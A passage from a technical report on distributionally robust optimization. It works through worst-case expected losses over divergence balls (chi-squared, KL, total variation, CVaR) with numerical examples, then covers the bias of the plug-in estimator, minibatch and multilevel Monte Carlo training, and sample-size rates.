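The infinite value has a sound basis, since a lognormal distribution can be hard to tell from one with a much heavier tail on limited data, but it gives the decision maker no way to compare decisions. Kruse and colleagues find the chi-squared answer too optimistic, because a chi-squared ball around a lognormal distribution contains lognormals with slightly heavier tails but no power laws. For distributions of this intermediate kind, they construct generators that grow faster than t log t but more slowly than any power t^k with k > 1. The resulting balls include power laws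 with a finite mean and exclude those without one. The user has to specify the heaviest tail to allow, and the data may not be enough to determine it.

Hu and Hong show that the worst-case expected loss can also be infinite over some other balls. By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation ball of radius r contains the KL ball of radius 2r², so the worst case over the total variation ball is also infinite for lognormal losses.

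For a KL ball of fixed radius, the worst-case expected loss around P̂n is finite even when the worst case around the true distribution is infinite, because reweighting a sample cannot raise its mean above the largest observed loss. If the true losses are lognormal, the worst case around P̂n grows without limit as the sample size increases.

### The reversed ball

The reverse KL ball limits D(P‖Q), which is the average of −log L under P. Its worst case also has a one-variable formula. Let c be any number at least as large as every possible loss. The average of a positive quantity is at least its geometric mean, so

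c − E_Q[ℓ] = E_P[L(c − ℓ)] ≥ exp(E_P[log L]) · exp(E_P[log(c − ℓ)]).

The first factor on the right is at least e^(−ρ) for every Q in the ball. The worst case is therefore at most

c − e^(−ρ) · exp(E_P[log(c − ℓ)]),

and for a finite sample the smallest of these bounds over c equals the worst case. The ratios are then proportional to 1/(c − ℓ).

For the five losses at ρ = 0.25, the best c is about 4.70. The gaps c − ℓ are 4.7, 3.7, 2.7, 1.7 and 0.7, with a geometric mean of 2.24, and the worst case is 4.70 − 0.779 × 2.24 = 2.96. The three divergences reach similar worst cases with different weights:

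| Loss | Chi-squared | KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.151 | 0.129 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.261 | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.450 | 0.498 |

The reversed ball around P̂n limits how much less likely the data can be under Q than under P̂n. Art Owen's empirical likelihood method compares reweightings of the sample by the same likelihood ratio, and it yields confidence intervals when the radius is proportional to 1/n.

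The two balls differ most in the tail. The reversed ball can put weight 1 − e^(−ρ) on an unseen point, and it can put the same weight on outcomes that P allows, however rare. At a radius of 0.1, the worst-case expected loss for a normal loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is therefore 0.45 over the KL ball and infinite over the reversed ball. Jin, Laeven and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Uncertainty Sets for Robust Risk Measures*, reach the same conclusion about the reversed ball for every nominal distribution with unbounded losses.

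Bounded losses show the difference too. At ρ = 0.25, the largest probability that each ball allows for a rare event is:

| Nominal probability | KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.8% | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7% | 22% |
| 1 in a billion | 1.6% | 22% |

The reverse KL column stays near 1 − e^(−0.25) no matter how rare the event is. The KL column falls towards zero, but only in proportion to 1/log(1/p), so the sample size needed to estimate a KL worst case can grow exponentially with the required accuracy.

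## Total variation balls and limits on the likelihood ratio

The worst case over a total variation ball of radius ρ takes probability ρ away from the lowest losses and puts it on the highest one. Its value is

R_TV(P) = ρ·M + (1 − ρ)·CVaR_{1−ρ}(P),

where M is the largest possible loss and CVaR_α is conditional value at risk at level α, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR is also a worst case in its own right, over the set of distributions whose likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/α.

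### Moving probability from the lowest losses to the highest

Total variation is the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For the five losses at ρ = 0.25, the opponent can therefore move 0.25. It should move all of this to the loss of 4, taking it from the lowest losses first. The loss of 0 has a weight of only 0.2, so the remaining 0.05 comes from the loss of 1.

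| Loss | Weight under P̂n | New weight | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 2.25 |

The expected loss is 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.95. The formula gives the same value, since the worst three quarters of the sample have an average loss of 1.95/0.75 = 2.6, and 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2.6 = 2.95.

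No distribution in the ball does worse. If Q's total variation from P is exactly ρ, then the smaller of the two probabilities at each outcome, summed over all outcomes, gives a shared probability of 1 − ρ. This shared probability never exceeds P's probability at any outcome, so it contributes at most as much loss as the worst 1 − ρ of P, which is (1 − ρ)·CVaR_{1−ρ}. The other ρ of Q's probability contributes at most ρ·M. If the total variation is less than ρ, the same argument gives a bound that is no larger, because the bound never falls as ρ rises.

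The worst-case expected loss for a sample is piecewise linear in ρ. For the five losses, it rises by 4 per unit of probability moved until the loss of 0 has no weight left, at ρ = 0.2. The rate then drops to 3, 2 and 1, and the worst case reaches 4 at ρ = 0.8. For small radii, it grows much more slowly than under the smooth divergences, where the increase is proportional to √ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the worst case is 2.04 under total variation and about 2.20 under the smooth divergences.

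Gotoh et al. and Li define total variation with the generator |t − 1|, without the factor ½, so a radius of 0.25 in this report is 0.5 in their papers.

### Which loss counts as the largest

In the restricted ball, M is the largest loss possible under P. For continuous distributions, it is the essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. For an empirical distribution, it is the largest observed loss. Kuhn and colleagues credit the formula for the restricted ball to Jiang and Guan and to Shapiro.

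Under the generalized definition, M is the largest loss among the possible outcomes, so raising M by 1 raises the worst case by ρ. If the largest possible loss is 10, the worst case for the five losses at ρ = 0.25 is 4.45 instead of 2.95.

If the loss has no upper limit, the generalized worst case is infinite at every positive radius. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves this with a mixture that puts weight 1 − ρ on P and weight ρ on a single outcome. The total variation between the mixture and P is at most ρ however large that outcome's loss is, so the expected loss can be arbitrarily large. The worst case over the restricted ball is also infinite when the loss is unbounded under P, because the weight ρ can be spread over all outcomes whose loss exceeds an arbitrarily high threshold. A normally distributed loss therefore has an infinite worst case over a total variation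 ball, although its worst case over a KL ball is finite. Even when M is finite, the total variation worst case may be hard to estimate because the outcome with loss M may be too rare to appear in the sample.

Kuhn and colleagues connect the total variation ball with Peter Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which an arbitrary source produces a fraction r of the data. Suppose r is 0.25 and the decision maker cares only about the other three quarters of the data. In the worst case, the contaminated records are the ones with the lowest losses, and the expected loss on the rest is the 2.6 calculated above. Now suppose that the past data are clean but an arbitrary source will produce a quarter of future outcomes. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. Both worst-case distributions lie in the total variation ball of radius 0.25. The ball's own worst case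 combines the two changes. It discards the quarter of the sample with the lowest losses and replaces it with the largest loss. A decision maker who expects only one kind of contamination can use a smaller set.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

Let α be a number between 0 and 1, and consider all distributions Q whose likelihood ratio L is at most 1/α everywhere. The generator for this set equals 0 up to t = 1/α and is infinite beyond. Under this generator every divergence is either 0 or infinite, so the ball is the same at every radius, and α sets its size instead of ρ. This is the CVaR set that the Cressie-Read balls approach for large k. Duchi and Namkoong describe the same limit through the Rényi divergence of infinite order, which is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The cap on L limits this divergence to log(1/α).

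With n observations, the cap limits each new weight to at most 1/(αn). Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) use this form for training in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. Gotoh and colleagues show that a greedy rule finds the worst case. It assigns the maximum weight to the largest loss and continues down the list until the weights add up to 1.

For the five losses at α = 0.5, the maximum weight is 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4. The losses of 4 and 3 each receive 0.4, the loss of 2 receives the remaining 0.2, and the losses of 0 and 1 receive zero weight. The worst-case expected loss is 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 3.2.

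The general formula comes from an inequality. For any number η and any L between 0 and 1/α that averages 1,

E_P[L·ℓ] = η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α,

because the right-hand side gives the maximum ratio to every loss above η and drops every loss below it. The two sides are equal if L does exactly that, with losses equal to η taking up whatever weight remains. Some η always makes this possible, so

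CVaR_α(P) = inf over η of { η + E_P[(ℓ − η)₊]/α }.

For the five losses at α = 0.5, the expression is 3.4 at η = 1, 3.2 at η = 2 and 3.4 at η = 3. The minimum is at η = 2, the loss at which the worst half of the sample begins.

Here, CVaR at level 0.05 means the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. Gotoh and colleagues, like much of the finance literature, call this the 95% CVaR.

When the cap is only slightly above 1, the amount by which CVaR exceeds the mean depends mostly on good outcomes, even though CVaR is best known as a measure of bad tails. Gotoh and colleagues show that for a cap of 1 + ε with small ε, the worst case exceeds the mean by about ε times the gap between the mean and the smallest loss. For the five losses at α = 0.9, the cap is 1.11 and the worst case is 2.22. The weight on the loss of 0 falls by 44%, and each of the other weights grows by 11%.

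The set can also have a floor. If L must lie between a and b, where a is below 1 and b above it, Gotoh and colleagues give the worst case as

a·E_P[ℓ] + (1 − a)·CVaR_s(P), with s = (1 − a)/(b − a).

With a = 0.5 and b = 2, s is 1/3. The five losses then get weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and the worst case is 2.8 instead of 3.2. Because a is positive, every observation keeps some weight. These limits are also symmetric, because a ratio between ½ and 2 stays in that range when P and Q are swapped.

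### The worst subpopulation

Duchi and Namkoong explain the cap in terms of groups of people. A distribution Q satisfies L ≤ 1/α exactly when P is a mixture

P = βQ + (1 − β)R

for some other distribution R and some share β of at least α. In words, Q describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the whole. To check this in one direction, note that the cap makes P − αQ nonnegative at every outcome. Dividing it by 1 − α gives a valid distribution R for the rest of the population (if α is below 1). In the other direction, P is at least βQ everywhere, so the ratio of Q to P is at most 1/β, which is at most 1/α.

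CVaR_α is therefore the mean loss of the worst subpopulation of share α. At α = 0.5, the worst half of the five-loss sample has weights of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the other half has weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss of 2 appears in both because each observation represents a fifth of the population, and that observation's fifth is split evenly between the two halves.

This result is useful because nobody has to name the groups in advance. If a model has a CVaR of 3.2 at α = 0.5, then no group that makes up at least half of the population has a mean loss above 3.2, whether age, region or an unrecorded variable defines the group. Duchi and Namkoong give an example in which the data come from several unlabelled groups, each scattered around its own mean, and the task is to choose one estimate with a small squared error. At α = 1 the best estimate is the overall mean. As α falls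 towards 0, the best estimate approaches the point whose distance to the furthest group mean is smallest. With nine tenths of the data around 0 and one tenth around 10, the estimate moves from 1 towards 5.

The bound can be much too high for real groups, because it defines the worst subpopulation by the loss itself. Suppose each person has a loss of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and nothing about a person predicts which. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 1, since the worst half consists of the people whose loss is 1. But any group identified beforehand has an expected loss of 0.5.

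Other f-divergence balls can be interpreted more loosely in terms of subpopulations. According to Duchi and Namkoong, the worst cases over these balls are also mixtures of CVaR values at different levels, so the size of the worst group is random. For example, the chi-squared worst case of 3 for the five losses at ρ = 0.25 is a weighted average of the mean losses in the worst 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the sample. These means are 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5, with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Duchi and Namkoong note that it is hard to translate a radius into a precise subpopulation size.

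### A loss with probability one in a million

Suppose the loss is 1 with probability p = 0.000001 and 0 otherwise. The worst-case expected loss is then the largest probability that the set allows for a loss of 1. Li uses two-valued losses like this as hard cases in proofs.

Total variation adds the radius to p. The chi-squared formula gives p + √(2ρp(1 − p)), and the KL value solves the equation for bad events in the previous section. CVaR multiplies p by 1/α, capped at 1. The table shows the results at ρ = 0.5, next to the worst cases for the five losses at the same radius.

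| Set | Worst-case probability of the rare loss | Worst case for the five losses |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.50 | 3.60 |
| Reverse KL | 0.39 | 3.29 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.24 | 3.31 |
| KL | 0.051 | 3.33 |
| Chi-squared | 0.001 | 3.37 |
| Cressie-Read, k = 4 | 0.00005 | 3.24 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 (no radius) | 0.000002 | 3.20 |

On the five losses, the sets' values differ by at most 0.4. On the rare loss, the total variation value is 250,000 times the CVaR value. Sets with a smaller f(t)/t at large likelihood ratios t give larger values on the rare loss. At large t, f(t)/t never exceeds ½ for total variation, while for CVaR it is infinite beyond the cap.

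These differences affect whether a decision maker would pay a sure cost of 0.01 to eliminate the rare loss. They would pay it with any of the first four sets in the table but not with any of the last three. A one-in-a-million estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of 50,000 if a model extrapolated it for an event that nobody has observed, but not if it is a defect rate counted over billions of parts.

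The same radius therefore gives different amounts of robustness under different divergences, and adjusting the radii fixes this for only one loss at a time. Matching the KL value of 0.051 for the rare loss requires a total variation radius of 0.051, a chi-squared radius of about 1,300 and a CVaR cap of about 51,000. With these settings and the KL radius unchanged, the worst case for the five losses is 2.20 under total variation, 3.33 under KL, and 4, the largest loss in the sample, under both chi-squared and CVaR.

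## The plug-in estimator, its computation and its bias

The plug-in estimator is the worst case over the ball around the empirical distribution P̂n instead of the unknown P0. Computing it takes little more than a search for one or two numbers. The estimate is too low on average, and the same bias affects training on small batches of data.

### The value and the decision

The term "plug-in estimator" can mean either a number or a decision. For a fixed decision θ, the plug-in value R_f(θ; P̂n) estimates the true worst case R_f(θ; P0). The plug-in decision is the θ with the smallest plug-in value. Li studies the value and calls it sample average approximation, which is also the name of the ordinary method, the case of radius zero.

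If the five losses 0 to 4 are a sample, the worst case of 3 over the chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 is a plug-in value. The worst case over the ball of the same radius around P0 could be higher or lower.

An error in the value does not always harm the decision. If the plug-in values of all decisions were 0.3 too low, the same decision would still have the lowest value. But if two decisions have true worst cases of 2.9 and 3.1, errors of 0.2 in opposite directions can reverse their order. Guaranteeing a bound on future losses therefore requires an accurate value, while training a model mainly requires a good decision.

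### From losses to a better decision

For a model with adjustable parameters θ, one round of the computation has four steps:

1. Compute the loss ℓ_i of the current model on each observation.
2. Search for the dual variables that give the worst case for these losses.
3. Convert the dual variables into a weight q_i for each observation.
4. Average the gradients of the losses with the weights q_i, and move θ a small step in the opposite direction.

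For a chi-squared ball, the weights are proportional to the excess losses (ℓ_i − η)₊, so step 2 only has to find η. Levy and colleagues use the condition that the average squared excess, divided by the square of the average excess, must equal 1 + 2ρ. This ratio rises with η, which allows a search by bisection. For the five losses at ρ = 0.4, the target is 1.8. The ratio is 1.5 at η = 0 and 1.94 at η = 1, so the solution lies between them. Halving the interval gives these trials:

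| Trial η | Ratio | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | raise η |
| 0.75 | 1.76 | raise η |
| 0.875 | 1.84 | lower η |
| 0.8125 | 1.799 | raise η slightly |

The search gives η = 0.8145. The excess losses are then 0, 0.186, 1.186, 2.186 and 3.186, and dividing them by their sum gives the weights 0, 0.028, 0.176, 0.324 and 0.472. The plug-in value is 3.24, which matches the earlier calculation for this radius. If the ratio stays below the target for every η, the worst case puts all the weight on the largest loss.

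The plug-in estimator can be computed with a sort for CVaR and a search over λ alone for a KL ball. Other smooth generators usually require a search over both λ and η in the general dual form. Li shows that if the losses lie between −B and B, the search can be limited to λ between 0 and 2B/ρ and η between −B and B. A very small λ causes numerical problems because the formula divides by it. Keeping λ above some floor λ₀ avoids this and raises the computed value by at most λ₀ρ.

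The gradient in step 4 is

∇R_f(θ; P̂n) = Σ q_i ∇ℓ(θ; x_i).

The formula treats the weights as fixed, although they change with θ. It is still correct because the weights already maximize the expected loss, so a small change in them has no first-order effect. When several sets of weights tie for the worst case, each gives a subgradient, which can replace the gradient when minimizing a convex function.

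Suppose raising one parameter changes the losses 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at rates of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. The average rate is 0, so a gradient step on the empirical risk would leave the parameter unchanged. With the chi-squared weights for ρ = 0.25, which are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the weighted rate is 0.1 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −1, so a small increase in the parameter lowers the worst-case expected loss.

### The cost of a round

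Sorting n losses takes on the order of n log n operations, and each bisection step takes about n. Averaging n gradients with d parameters takes on the order of nd operations, so finding the weights is a small part of the computation when the model is large.

The larger drawback is that each step uses the whole dataset. Ordinary training estimates the gradient from a few random examples, and for convex losses it needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations to come within ε of the optimum, whatever the size of the dataset. According to Levy and colleagues, the method above needs on the order of N/ε² evaluations for a dataset of N examples. Computing the weights within a small random batch would reduce the computation per step, but the bias of the plug-in value then becomes a problem.

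### Why the value is too low on average

For fixed λ and η, the expression inside the dual form,

E_P[λ f*((ℓ − η)/λ)] + λρ + η,

is an average under P plus a constant. It is therefore linear in P, which means that its value at a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of its values at each. R_f(P) is the minimum of these linear functions over λ and η, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. Each observation has distribution P0, so the average of P̂n over all possible samples is P0. Jensen's inequality for concave functions then gives

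E[R_f(P̂n)] ≤ R_f(P0).

The downward bias comes from a selection effect like the optimizer's curse. For any fixed λ and η, the sample average is an unbiased estimate of an upper bound on the true worst case. The plug-in estimator minimizes this average over λ and η, which tends to select values for which the sample average is below its expectation. Choosing θ with the same sample adds a second selection effect, so the smallest plug-in value over all decisions is also, on average, at most the smallest true worst case.

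Concavity also shows that the bias never gets worse as n grows. The empirical distribution of n + 1 observations is the average of the n + 1 empirical distributions that each leave out one observation. Its worst case is therefore at least the average of theirs, so E[R_f(P̂n)] cannot fall as n grows.

For a fixed decision, the plug-in value is at least the sample mean, because the ball contains P̂n. Its expectation therefore lies between the true expected loss and the true worst case.

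### A loss of 0 or 1

Let the loss be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider CVaR at α = 0.5. The worst half of the population has a loss of 1, so the true value is 1. In a sample of size n with k losses of 1, each observation can receive a weight of at most 2/n, so the plug-in value is the smaller of 2k/n and 1.

With one observation, the plug-in value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its expectation is 0.5. With two observations, it is 0 only if both losses are 0, which has probability 1/4, so the expectation is 0.75. The table extends the calculation to larger samples and adds the chi-squared ball of radius 0.5, for which the true worst case is also 1.

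| Sample size n | Expected CVaR plug-in value | Expected chi-squared plug-in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.8125 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 0.925 |
| 100 | 0.960 | 0.979 |

A sample with too many losses of 1 still gives an estimate of 1, while a sample with too few gives a lower estimate, so the errors do not cancel. For large n, the CVaR bias is about 0.4/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

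### How large the bias can be

For losses between 0 and B, Levy and colleagues prove that the bias is at most a constant times the following:

| Worst case | Limit on the bias |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B/√(αn) |
| Chi-squared constraint with radius ρ | B√((1 + ρ) log n / n) |
| Chi-squared penalty with multiplier λ | B²/(λn) |
| Any of these, if the quantiles of the loss rise at a rate of at most G | G/n |

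The CVaR limit comes from observations near the cutoff, the loss at which the worst fraction α of the population begins. The worst fraction α of a sample includes some observations from just below the true cutoff and misses some from just above it. This affects a fraction of about √(α/n) of the population. If the loss jumps by B at the cutoff, as it does in the 0-or-1 example, the error is about B√(α/n)/α = B/√(αn).

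If the loss rises smoothly through the cutoff, the losses on the two sides differ by only about G times the width of the band, so the error is about G/n. For a loss uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the CVaR bias at α = 0.5 and n = 100 is 0.0025, compared with 0.040 for the 0-or-1 loss. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that bounding G at all quantiles is a strong assumption that fails when the losses form separate clusters, but for CVaR the bound only has to hold near the cutoff.

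Since chi-squared worst cases are mixtures of CVaR values, Levy and colleagues obtain the limit for the constraint by averaging the CVaR limits.

The penalized estimator has a smaller bias because λ is fixed and only η is estimated from the sample. The dual expression is flat in η at its minimum, so an error in η of order 1/√n changes the value by order 1/n. When λ is large enough that no weight reaches zero, the penalized value is the mean plus the variance divided by 2λ. All the bias then comes from dividing by n in the sample variance, and dividing by n − 1 removes it.

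Two-valued losses show that the first three limits have the right order, up to the logarithm. For the chi-squared constraint, the hard case is a loss that equals B with probability 1/(1 + 2ρ), the smallest probability at which the worst case reaches its maximum. Away from that point the bias can be much smaller. The fair 0-or-1 loss is the hard case when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 0.125, its worst case is 0.75 and the bias is about 0.125/n, or 0.00125 for 100 observations.

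The bounds show how the bias scales, but they are too loose to correct an estimate. With the constant from the proof, the CVaR bound is 3B/√(αn). In the 0-or-1 example at n = 100, this gives 0.42, about ten times the actual bias.

### Small batches and biased gradients

Suppose each training step draws a random batch of n examples, computes the worst-case weights within the batch, and uses the weighted gradient. The expected value of this gradient is the gradient of E[R_f(θ; P̂n)], the average plug-in value for samples of size n. Training therefore minimizes that average instead of R_f(θ; P0).

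In a batch of one, the only example has weight 1 whatever the divergence or radius, so training minimizes the ordinary expected loss. Training with larger batches can still select the wrong decision. For example, a constant loss of 0.9 is better than the fair 0-or-1 loss, whose true CVaR is 1. With batches of 10, however, the average plug-in value of the 0-or-1 loss is 0.877, so training selects it. With batches of 100, the average is 0.960 and training selects the constant loss.

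Training on the dual form avoids this bias. For CVaR, the dual form is an average over examples once η is fixed, so a single random example gives an unbiased gradient for θ and η together. The gradient with respect to θ is zero for examples with a loss below η and 1/α times the usual size for the others, which makes it noisy when α is small. The number of gradient evaluations needed grows as 1/(α²ε²), compared with about 1/(αε²) for the best method of Levy and colleagues. The dual form of the chi-squared constraint also divides by λ, and Levy and colleagues cite an earlier report that training on it failed to converge.

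They instead accept the bias and choose a batch large enough to keep it below half the target error. For CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, the variance of the gradient also falls in proportion to 1/n as the batch grows.

The chi-squared constraint lacks this property. Levy and colleagues construct an example in which a rare loss of 1 is absent from half of all batches and the other losses are either 0 or 1/(30n). When the rare loss is absent, the worst case often puts all the weight on the tiny positive losses. When it is present, those losses are almost the same as 0 by comparison, and the weight spreads over the zero losses too. The gradient therefore varies a lot from batch to batch, however large the batches are.

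In their experiments, small batches worked much better than the theory guarantees. They trained linear classifiers on features that existing neural networks extracted from labelled photographs from ImageNet and a set of handwritten digits mixed with some typed ones. Batches larger than 10 usually caused little loss of accuracy in the training objective, except with the chi-squared constraint on the digits. The bias in the value was as large as predicted, but the decisions that minimized the true objective and its batch version were more alike than expected.

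### Multilevel Monte Carlo

A batch of thousands has little bias but requires computing thousands of gradients per step. Multilevel Monte Carlo gives the same gradient on average with much less computation. Levy and colleagues adapted Jose Blanchet and Peter Glynn's version of the method.

The method starts with the gradient from a small batch of n₀ examples and adds a correction for the bias. For a batch of size k, the correction is the batch's gradient minus the average of the gradients from its two halves. Its expected value is the change in the expected gradient when the batch size doubles from k/2 to k. Adding the corrections for batches of 2n₀, 4n₀ and so on up to n would therefore give an estimate with the same expected value as the gradient from a batch of n.

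The method picks one correction at random instead of computing them all, and divides it by the probability of picking it. Each doubling of the batch size halves that probability, except that the two largest sizes are equally likely. With n₀ = 10 and n = 10,240, a step uses 110 examples on average and has the same expected gradient, and therefore the same bias, as a batch of 10,240.

For CVaR and the chi-squared penalty, the total computation this method needs matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that Levy and colleagues prove for any method. For the chi-squared constraint, the corrections can be too noisy, so they instead minimize the penalized objective plus λρ jointly over θ and λ, dividing the range of λ into intervals whose ends differ by a factor of two. The computation grows as ρ/ε³, while the best known lower bound is ρ/ε², so a better method may exist.

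In practice, the noise outweighs the saving. In the example above, the largest correction has a probability of 1/512, so it enters the gradient multiplied by 512. The table shows how many minutes each method took to come within 2% of the best training objective for the chi-squared penalty.

| Method | ImageNet | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Batches of 10 | 850 | not reached |
| Batches of 50 | 116 | 24 |
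| Batches of 500 | 29 | 5.8 |
| Batches of 5,000 | 16.5 | 4.4 |
| Multilevel Monte Carlo, n₀ = 10 | not reached | not reached |
| Whole dataset | 380 | 37 |

The times for small batches include software overhead, Levy and colleagues ran everything on four processors, and the comparison covers only linear models. Still, a plain batch of a few hundred or a few thousand examples was clearly the better choice in these experiments.

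### Bias bounds for policy learning

Policy learning uses past records of treatments and outcomes to decide whom to treat in future. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) considers treatment rules that must also work when the population changes. The rule maximizes a reward, so the worst case is the lowest expected reward, and the plug-in estimate of it is too high on average. If the loss is defined as the negative reward, this is the same downward bias as before.

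For treatment effects between −M and M, Mandal states bias bounds of M/√(αn) for CVaR, 2M√((1 + 2ρ)/n) for chi-squared and Mρ/√n for KL. The CVaR bound follows Levy and colleagues but omits their constant. The chi-squared bound would remove their logarithm, but the proof does not support this because its last step replaces a term of order n^(−1/4) with one of order n^(−1/2).

The KL limit on the bias does not hold in general, because its proof drops a minus sign when it rewrites 1/√α as a logarithm. A counterexample is the earlier loss, which equals 1 with probability one in a million. At a KL radius of 0.5, its true worst case is 0.051. A sample of 1,000 almost never contains a loss of 1, so the expected plug-in value is about 0.0001. The bias is about 0.05, which exceeds the stated limit of 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016.

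Mandal also reduces the bias by splitting the sample, using one part to choose λ and η for each treatment rule and the other to compute the average in the dual form. This removes the selection effect, because the second part has no influence on λ and η. For losses, the expected estimate is then at least the true worst case, because any fixed λ and η give an upper bound.

In the 0-or-1 example with CVaR at α = 0.5, the expression η + E[(ℓ − η)₊]/0.5 equals 1 for every η between 0 and 1, so the estimate is unbiased if η comes from a separate sample. However, individual estimates can then exceed 1, the largest value the true worst case can take, and each part of the computation uses only some of the data.

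For KL, Mandal proves that the remaining bias at the best rule is of order (log n)/n if the optimal λ stays away from zero and the size of the treatment effect varies between people. Much of this rate is due to those conditions, because under them the argument that Levy and colleagues use for the penalty also shows that the ordinary plug-in value of a fixed rule has a bias of order 1/n. The result for chi-squared also requires a small radius, and the proof method fails for CVaR because its dual form has corners and flat stretches.

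## How much data the plug-in estimator needs at a fixed radius

When the radius stays fixed, the plug-in value R_f(P̂n) approaches the true worst case R_f(P0) as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on the divergence. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and B. At radius zero the plug-in value is the sample average, so by Hoeffding's inequality a multiple of B²/ε² observations brings it within ε of the expected loss with high probability, whatever P0 is. At a positive radius, the number of observations needed can grow exponentially in 1/ε for a KL ball, and for a total variation ball no number is enough for every P0.

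### Rates for Cressie-Read balls

Take a Cressie-Read ball of order k > 1 and let k* = k/(k − 1), as in the dual form. For a fixed decision, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the error of the plug-in value is at most of order

n^(−1/max(2, k*)),

up to a logarithmic factor. The proof first shows that the plug-in value stays close to its own average over samples, and then that the downward bias of this average shrinks at the same rate.

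| Order k | k* | Error shrinks in proportion to | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 2 (chi-squared) | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as much |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times as much |
| 1.1 | 11 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times as much |

The bound describes the rate well but is far too loose to use as an error bar. For a chi-squared radius of 0.25, B = 1 and a million observations, it bounds the error at about 0.5 with 95% confidence. For a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the typical error at that sample size is 0.0005.

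The slow rates arise because high moments are hard to estimate. The dual form contains the norm of order k* of the excess losses, (E[(ℓ − η)₊^k*])^(1/k*). If a loss equals B with probability p and 0 otherwise, its norm of order k* is B·p^(1/k*). Let p = 1/n. About 37% of samples of size n then contain no loss of B, so they give an estimate of 0 when the true norm is B·n^(−1/k*). With k* = 3 and n = 1,000, the estimate from such a sample is too low by B/10, although a loss of B has a probability of only one in a thousand. If k* is 2 or less, the error is at most B/√n, which is the size of ordinary sampling error.

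Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds of the same order in n for every possible estimator, using an argument due to Lucien Le Cam. The argument takes two distributions that are hard to tell apart from n observations but whose worst cases differ, so any estimate must be wrong for at least one of them. Duchi and Namkoong use pairs of distributions with two-valued losses like the one above.

The lower bounds also cover other generators. If f is strictly convex at 1 and smooth at a few points, the error for some distributions is at least of order n^(−1/2). If f(t) grows no faster than t^k, the error for some distributions is at least of order n^(−1/k*). The KL generator t log t − t + 1 grows more slowly than t^k for every k above 1, so the worst-case KL error over all distributions shrinks more slowly than n^(−ε) for every ε > 0.

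### From values to decisions

Suppose the plug-in value is within e of the true worst case for every decision at once. Then the plug-in decision's true worst case is at most 2e above the best possible one. The plug-in decision minimizes the plug-in value, so its plug-in value is no larger than that of the best decision. Replacing the plug-in value with the true worst case changes each side of this inequality by at most e, which gives the bound of 2e.

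Duchi and Namkoong obtain such a uniform bound by choosing finitely many representative models so that every model's losses are close to some representative's on every data point. If the models have d parameters in a bounded region, and the loss changes at a limited rate as the parameters vary, this multiplies the error bound by about √d. Their upper and lower bounds depend on n in the same way, but on d differently.

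The covering argument fails for some simple models. *Rademacher Complexity for Distributionally Robust Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) gives the example of classifiers that label a number 1 if it lies in a given interval and 0 otherwise. Any two different intervals disagree at some number, where one classifier has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so no finite set of intervals is close to all the others. Zhou and Liu instead use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random signs, and obtain a bound of order n^(−1/(2k*)). This is n^(−1/4) for chi-squared, compared with n^(−1/2) where covering works.

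The slower rate comes from the method of proof. The average of (ℓ − η)₊^k* has an error of order n^(−1/2), and taking the k*-th root increases this to order n^(−1/(2k*)) only when the average is close to zero. In the interval example, the chi-squared worst case depends only on the classifier's error probability p, and for small p it behaves like √p. Standard results for intervals bound the error in √p by about √(log n/n) for all intervals at once, so the plug-in decision achieves a much faster rate than n^(−1/4).

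Choosing a good decision can be as hard as estimating the value. Duchi and Namkoong prove lower bounds for decisions with the same powers of n, using losses of the form θx. For a simpler example, suppose a decision maker with a KL radius of 0.25 can pay a sure cost of 0.014 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If that loss has probability one in a million, its worst-case probability is 0.027, and paying is better. If the loss is impossible, not paying is better. A sample of 10,000 almost certainly contains no such loss in either case, so any rule will choose an option about 0.013 worse than the best one in at least one of the two cases.

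### Sample size and the growth of the generator

Li uses one property of the generator, the growth of f(t)/t, to derive sample sizes for estimating the value of a fixed decision. Let G(y) be the smallest ratio t ≥ 1 at which f(t)/t reaches y. If f grows superlinearly, G(y) is finite for every y.

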